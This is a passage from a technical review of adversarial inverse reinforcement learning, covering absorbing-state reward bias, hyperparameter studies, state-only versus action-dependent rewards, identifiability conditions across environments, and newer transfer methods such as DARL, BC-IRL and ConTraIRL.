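In many simulated tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Most implementations then stop adding rewards, which is equivalent to giving the agent zero reward from then on. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this convention can influence behavior more than the learned reward does.

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an agent accumulates reward for as long as it stays alive. On Hopper, an agent given an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved.

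The same bonus is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In one of their examples, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner returns once from state 2 to state 1 before reaching the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D = 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78. The learner's path earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44, which gives it an incentive to keep making detours.

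AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, which avoids a permanent bias in one direction. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behavior from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The agent may therefore first learn to fall over, because that ends the episode and stops the negative rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a separate state, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn that state's reward. The reward becomes low if the expert rarely falls and the learner often does. Adding the end state's whole future value to the last step, as Arnob later did, proved much less stable than learning that value step by step.

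These experiments all concern imitation, but the problem is likely to be worse after transfer. The unknown constant in g can reward or penalize longer episodes, and a disabled ant may fall in situations where the intact one did not. Rescaling the reward in the video-game experiments has the same side effect, because changing the mean reward changes whether longer episodes are rewarded or penalized. If episodes cannot have a fixed length, transferring the learned reward of the end state together with g should reduce the problem.

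### How many other choices matter?

AIRL has too many settings to vary one at a time. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) is the largest attempt to sort them out. It uses a single program that covers most versions of AIRL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic, with 57 adjustable settings. Even two options per setting would give more than 10^17 combinations, so the researchers drew each setting independently at random and trained over 120,000 agents. They then dropped the clearly inferior options and ran a second experiment with the rest. Random draws make it possible to compare, say, two kinds of regularization averaged over all the other settings, whereas a small study might find a difference that exists only at the learning rate it used.

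The study examines AIRL's shaping term and its subtraction of log π, along with the choice of algorithm, the discriminator's training and regularization, and the use of human demonstrations in place of synthetic ones. It measures imitation. The studies of transfer are much smaller, and they leave many of the same choices untested:

| Choice | Evidence from transfer with AIRL | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
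| Action as an input to g | Varied by Fu and colleagues and by Qureshi and colleagues | Few tasks |
| Algorithm in the source stage | Varied by Zhang and colleagues | Training length also differed |
| Algorithm in the target stage | Varied by Zhang and colleagues | Only 1 million steps |
| Time at which training stops | Varied by Zhang and colleagues | Only late rewards learned with PPO |
| Gradient penalty and bottleneck | Varied by Peng and colleagues | Only mazes |
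| Learned reward for the end of an episode | Imitation only | – |
| Reward rescaling | Imitation only | – |
| Linear function or neural network for g | Differs between studies | Never varied alone |

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Every transfer score in this table is measured with the true reward in the target environment. Outside artificial tasks, users can't compute this score, so they must choose an algorithm, a penalty and a stopping time by some other measure.

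Choosing training settings by how well the policy imitates the expert in the source environment can produce a reward that transfers poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAC imitated the expert better than PPO did over the same number of steps, but the rewards learned with SAC transferred worse.

Retraining a policy on the frozen reward in the source environment would be more informative, and comparing the resulting policy with the demonstrations doesn't require the true reward. But this check cannot detect whether the reward depends on the source environment's dynamics, as Luo, Cao and Yu's averaged GAIL discriminators did.

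A user could also build a practice target by changing the source environment and choosing a simple task with a known reward, then keep the settings that transfer best there. One practice change may not be enough. On Zhang and colleagues' first pair, the moved barrier, PPO and SAC both did well in the target stage, and they differed only on the other four pairs. Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint test suggests that the exact stopping time matters little with PPO in the source stage, which would leave one fewer setting to choose.

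Finally, people can watch the new policy and easily see whether the ant is crawling forward or lying on its back. Judging a dozen finished policies takes far less effort than scoring millions of steps of training. This works only where success is easy to recognize and a failed trial in the target environment has minor consequences. Every trained policy needs this check, not just one per group of settings, because plain AIRL in the C-maze sometimes transferred and sometimes failed with the same settings.

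## What if the true reward depends on actions, or one environment is not enough?

A state-only reward cannot represent a goal such as saving effort, so AIRL's state-only version learns a wrong reward for such a goal however much data it has. Letting the reward depend on actions brings back the ambiguity the restriction was meant to remove. Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve it, but if data is limited, this works only when the two environments differ enough. Some newer methods that drop the restriction or use a different one score higher than AIRL, but they were evaluated on different tests from the original ones. The method tested on ants with disabled legs also uses expert data from the target environment.

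### What a state-only reward leaves out

The earlier two-state world has a reward of 1 in state 1, a reward of 0 in state 2, and the actions "stay" and "switch". If "switch" also subtracts 1 from the reward, then at γ = 0.9 the entropy-regularized expert stays in state 1 about 92% of the time but leaves state 2 only about 60% of the time.

No state-only reward can produce this behavior. With such a reward, the agent's choice depends only on where its actions lead, and both states offer the same two destinations. It would therefore head for state 1 equally often from either state. Cao and colleagues' check of the state-only assumption would detect a gap like the one between 92% and 60%.

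The best state-only fit is a compromise. The expert spends about 88% of its time in state 1, and a maximum-entropy fit to long-run data reproduces this by heading for state 1 88% of the time from both states. The fitted reward of state 1 is then 2.23 higher than that of state 2, more than twice the true difference. (AIRL may settle on a somewhat different number, because its discriminator cannot reach one half everywhere here.)

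Now swap the effects of the two actions, so that the agent has to make an effort to remain in state 1.

| | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the state-only fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original: remains in state 1 | 92% | 88% |
| Original: moves from state 2 to state 1 | 60% | 88% |
| Original: average true reward per step | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Swapped: remains in state 1 | 41% | 88% |
| Swapped: moves from state 2 to state 1 | 84% | 88% |
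| Swapped: average true reward per step | 0.28 | 0.09 |

With the state-only fit, the agent loses 9% of its reward in the source environment and about two thirds of it after the swap, where random behavior would earn zero. So a fit that looks acceptable in the source environment can be of little use in the target.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* that a learner should not recover a reward for taking an action, because the action's quality depends on the dynamics. This is a good argument about an action's consequences, which belong in the value function. It doesn't cover penalties for the action itself, such as one for the energy a motor command uses whether or not the leg moves.

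### The econirl simulations

econirl's *Simulation Study* runs AIRL on two synthetic problems with known rewards, one that meets the conditions of the theory and one that does not. AIRL receives the demonstrations, the transition probabilities and a list of features from which to build the reward.

The problem that meets the conditions is the 16-state one described earlier. Its reward is a weighted sum of four features of the state. AIRL therefore has only four weights to find and does not have to estimate the dynamics. econirl reports these errors:

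| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Policy, total variation distance | 0.006 |
| Reward, normalized | 0.100 |
| Value function, normalized | 0.110 |
| Q-function, normalized | 0.120 |

The low policy error is weaker evidence for the reward than it looks. In this run, econirl trained the policy on the shaped score, which includes the term in h, so we can't tell whether g alone would lead to the same policy. The documentation also lists small losses after the reward shifts (0.0029) and after an action is removed (0.0050), but like the loss after the transitions change, these come from running the old policy unchanged.

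In the other problem, the reward depends on the action. AIRL fails every check there, although econirl lists no error figures for the run. According to econirl, AIRL fails because its state-only reward cannot represent the differences between actions that drive the expert's behavior, and tuning would not help. Adding the action to g would not help either, because nothing would then force the shaping into h.

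This second problem does contain information that another method could use. It has an "exit" action with a known reward, which leads to a state the agent never leaves. Suppose that exiting earns nothing and that the final state has value zero. The Q-value of exiting is then zero everywhere, and the identity log π = Q − V gives

V(s) = −log π(exit | s)

If the expert exits from a state 5% of the time, the value V of that state is log 20 ≈ 3.0. Once V is known in every state, Cao and colleagues' general formula gives the reward of every other action. For these problems, econirl recommends AIRL-Het, an extension of AIRL that uses such anchors.

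### Adding a second environment

Without an anchor, a second environment can supply the missing information. The expert's policy in one environment does not determine the value function, which leaves one unknown per state. A second environment with the same reward adds its own unknown value function, but both value functions must imply the same reward for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations for 2n unknowns.

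Cao and colleagues state when these equations are enough. Let w and w̃ be possible errors in the two value functions, and let E and Ẽ be averages over next states in the two environments. The errors go unnoticed if

w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γẼ[w̃(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

"Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" considers two experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future at different rates. Let w and w̃ be functions of the state, each used to shape the reward in one of the environments. The pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" if the two shaping terms can be equal for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The two experts' policies then determine the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. The dynamics can be the same in both environments if the experts' discount rates differ.

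The original and swapped versions of the two-state world form such a pair, so we can recover the cost of switching from the expert's choices in both. Write D for V(1) − V(2) in the original world and D′ for the same difference in the swapped one. Comparing the two actions in state 1 gives the cost of switching in two ways:

cost = 2.42 − 0.9D = 0.36 + 0.9D′

Comparing "stay" in state 1 with "stay" in state 2 gives the difference between the states' rewards, also in two ways:

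difference = 0.84 + 0.1D = −0.35 + 1.9D′

The solution is D ≈ 1.58 and D′ ≈ 0.71, which gives the correct value of 1 for both the cost and the difference. With only the original world, any value of D would fit.

Rolland and colleagues expressed the requirement as a rank test in 2022. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

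rank [ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2n − 1

The matrix E repeats each state's value once for every action, and P₀ and P₁ average the next state's value under the two dynamics. The rank can't reach 2n, because both environments always leave a constant undetermined. The rank is 3 for the original and swapped worlds, which is the required number for two states.

### How different must the environments be?

The rank test assumes that the experts' policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly the test can mislead when they are not. In their example, state 1 has a reward of 1 and state 0 has none. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except for one action in state 0 that raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

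The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. Yet the reversed reward, −1 in state 1, fits the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. At β = 0.01, the second expert chooses the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. The deviation from an even split would reach two standard errors only after roughly 200,000 observed choices in that state.

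The mistake is costly in a new environment where the agent can either remain in state 0 or move to state 1 for good. Training on the reversed reward keeps it in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, for an expected loss of 4.81. (The paper's formula for this environment puts the choice in state 1, but its figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behavior cannot reveal. The sets for two environments always share the constants, and the "second principal angle" θ₂ measures how close they come to sharing anything else. If each expert loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward in its own environment, a policy trained on that reward in any other environment loses at most

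ε = ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ₂/2) )

When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound four times larger. The constant C depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the type of entropy bonus. If the entropy bonus is the usual one, the largest reward and the entropy weight are both 1, and γ = 0.9, the bound contains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large. The formula is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

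The researchers tested the prediction in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They gave the two experts different wind directions and varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, from 1,000 to a million per expert. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned reward then transferred better, both to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with relabeled actions.

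One environment can be enough if the change is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single expert also works approximately under similar dynamics, even if it depends on the action. A moved wall or a disabled leg is unlikely to count as similar. A bound from Viano and colleagues gives an idea of how quickly such guarantees run out. It covers a learner that tries to visit the same states as an expert in another environment, and limits the resulting loss to

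γR / (1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the largest total change in next-state probabilities for any state and action. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the first factor is 90. In a deterministic world, redirecting one action in one state makes d equal to 2, so the bound is 180, although no two policies' returns can differ by more than 20.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

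If someone can easily vary the environment, they can choose the variations that reveal most about the reward. Villin and colleagues do this in two phases. They first collect demonstrations from all available environments in turn, then repeatedly pick the environment where the expert's choices should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Their method allows the reward to depend on the action, but requires it to be a weighted sum of known features.

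They tested this on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and ten sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. In one test the ten sets were about equally different from each other, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Largest loss × 100, equally different | Largest loss × 100, unequally different |
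|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| All environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Learning an action-dependent reward worked worse than copying the policy when there was one source environment, but much better when there were several that differed equally from one another. The choice of environments mattered mainly when some were nearly redundant. Villin and colleagues did not test AIRL, so the table doesn't show whether a state-only reward learned from one environment would have done better.

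In another test, with 100 random mazes, active choice was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In these mazes the expert moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

These methods all need an expert in every source environment. For the ant, that would mean recording experts with different bodies, such as one with a single weak leg. Recording an expert with the same two legs disabled would leave little need to transfer a reward.

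### Removing information about the dynamics

Luo, Cao and Yu kept a single source environment but let the reward depend on the action. Their method, DARL (dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning), changes GAIL in two ways. First, one network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes, together called z, instead of the raw state and action. Second, training penalizes the mutual information between z and the next state, so that the discriminator has little information from which to reconstruct the source environment's dynamics.

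To estimate this information, another network learns to predict the next state from z. The encoders then learn to make that network's predictions match the true next state no better than a state drawn at random from the data. DARL's other change addresses forgetting by saving the discriminator every five iterations and averaging the rewards from all of the roughly 100 saved versions.

Luo, Cao and Yu trained new policies on this reward under changed gravity. The learned return and the true return moved in the same direction in 91% to 94% of policy updates, depending on the robot, compared with 24% to 61% for the two versions of AIRL. The new policies also had scores close to those of policies trained on the true reward.

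Removing information about the next state can also remove information that the reward needs. For example, the ant's forward velocity is a good predictor of its next state, but it is also the main part of the standard ant's reward. Luo, Cao and Yu found that too strong a penalty discards useful information, and they used a penalty weight of 0.0003 for Hopper and 1.0 for the ant. They do not offer a way to choose this weight without the true reward. DARL's ant also did worse than GAIL's old policy once joint damping changed as well.

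AIRL imitated the expert well on most of the robots in this study, so it was a working baseline. But it shared its general settings with the other methods and used only its final reward, while DARL averaged many rewards. The study does not show whether DARL would still beat AIRL if AIRL were tuned for transfer or if its saved rewards were averaged in the same way.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

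AIRL and other maximum-entropy methods can learn a reward that is high only along the demonstrated paths. To address this, Szot and colleagues developed BC-IRL, which trains a policy on the current reward, compares that policy's actions with the expert's, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy matches the expert better. A reward that already trains a policy to match the expert needs no further change, even if it is also high far from the demonstrations.

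BC-IRL had more than twice the success rate of the baseline IRL methods in its harder tests. On the robot arm, the reward from AIRL, one of those baselines, worked well except in the largest target cube, so BC-IRL's advantage there appears to lie in reaching more distant targets.

That is a different problem from a disabled leg, because the arm's dynamics never changed. BC-IRL's criterion also can't separate the reward from the dynamics by itself, because the logarithm of the expert's policy would satisfy it while transferring no better than the old policy.

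### Separate codes for the body and the goal

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested a method on ants with disabled legs. They describe each task by its dynamics, such as which legs work, and its goal, such as running left. The target task combines dynamics and a goal that each appear in the demonstrations, but never together.

ConTraIRL trains one encoder to give similar codes to expert states from the same body, whatever the goal, and another to give similar codes to expert states with the same goal, whatever the body. Each movement is divided into 20 phases, and both encoders compare only states from the same phase. The reward for a state is the similarity between its body code and the average expert code for that body and phase, plus the similarity between its goal code and the average expert code for that goal and phase. The separation is incomplete, since a small classifier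 could still guess the goal correctly from the body code 44% of the time, when chance is 25%.

TraIRL, a 2025 method by Gui and Doshi, learns a single encoding of the state, shared across environments. For the ant, Gui and colleagues used 44 combinations of working legs and direction as sources and 12 as targets, with one, two or three legs working and four possible directions. The scores below are fractions of the expert's return in the target tasks.

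| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AIRL, adapted | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The adapted AIRL learns a state-only reward that also takes the body and goal as inputs. It is a stronger baseline than many earlier ones because Gui and colleagues tuned every baseline by grid search with the same budget. But they trained its policies with SAC, which has led to poor transfer with AIRL in other work, and did not try PPO or TRPO. On the ant, ConTraIRL's lead of 0.11 over AIRL is no larger than the standard deviation of AIRL's scores across tasks and runs.

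These scores also depend on information that the original AIRL did not have. Every method received phase labels and 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in each target task. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 with 20% of the states to 0.53 with 10%, 0.27 with 5%, and 0.04 with none, which corresponds to Fu and colleagues' test. ConTraIRL's reward also does not depend on the action, so it does not help with goals that include effort.

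When only the body changed and the goal stayed the same, ConTraIRL and TraIRL both scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on all four robots. Both methods again used expert states from the target. This setting is the closest to the original disabled-ant experiment, but Gui and colleagues report no AIRL score for it.
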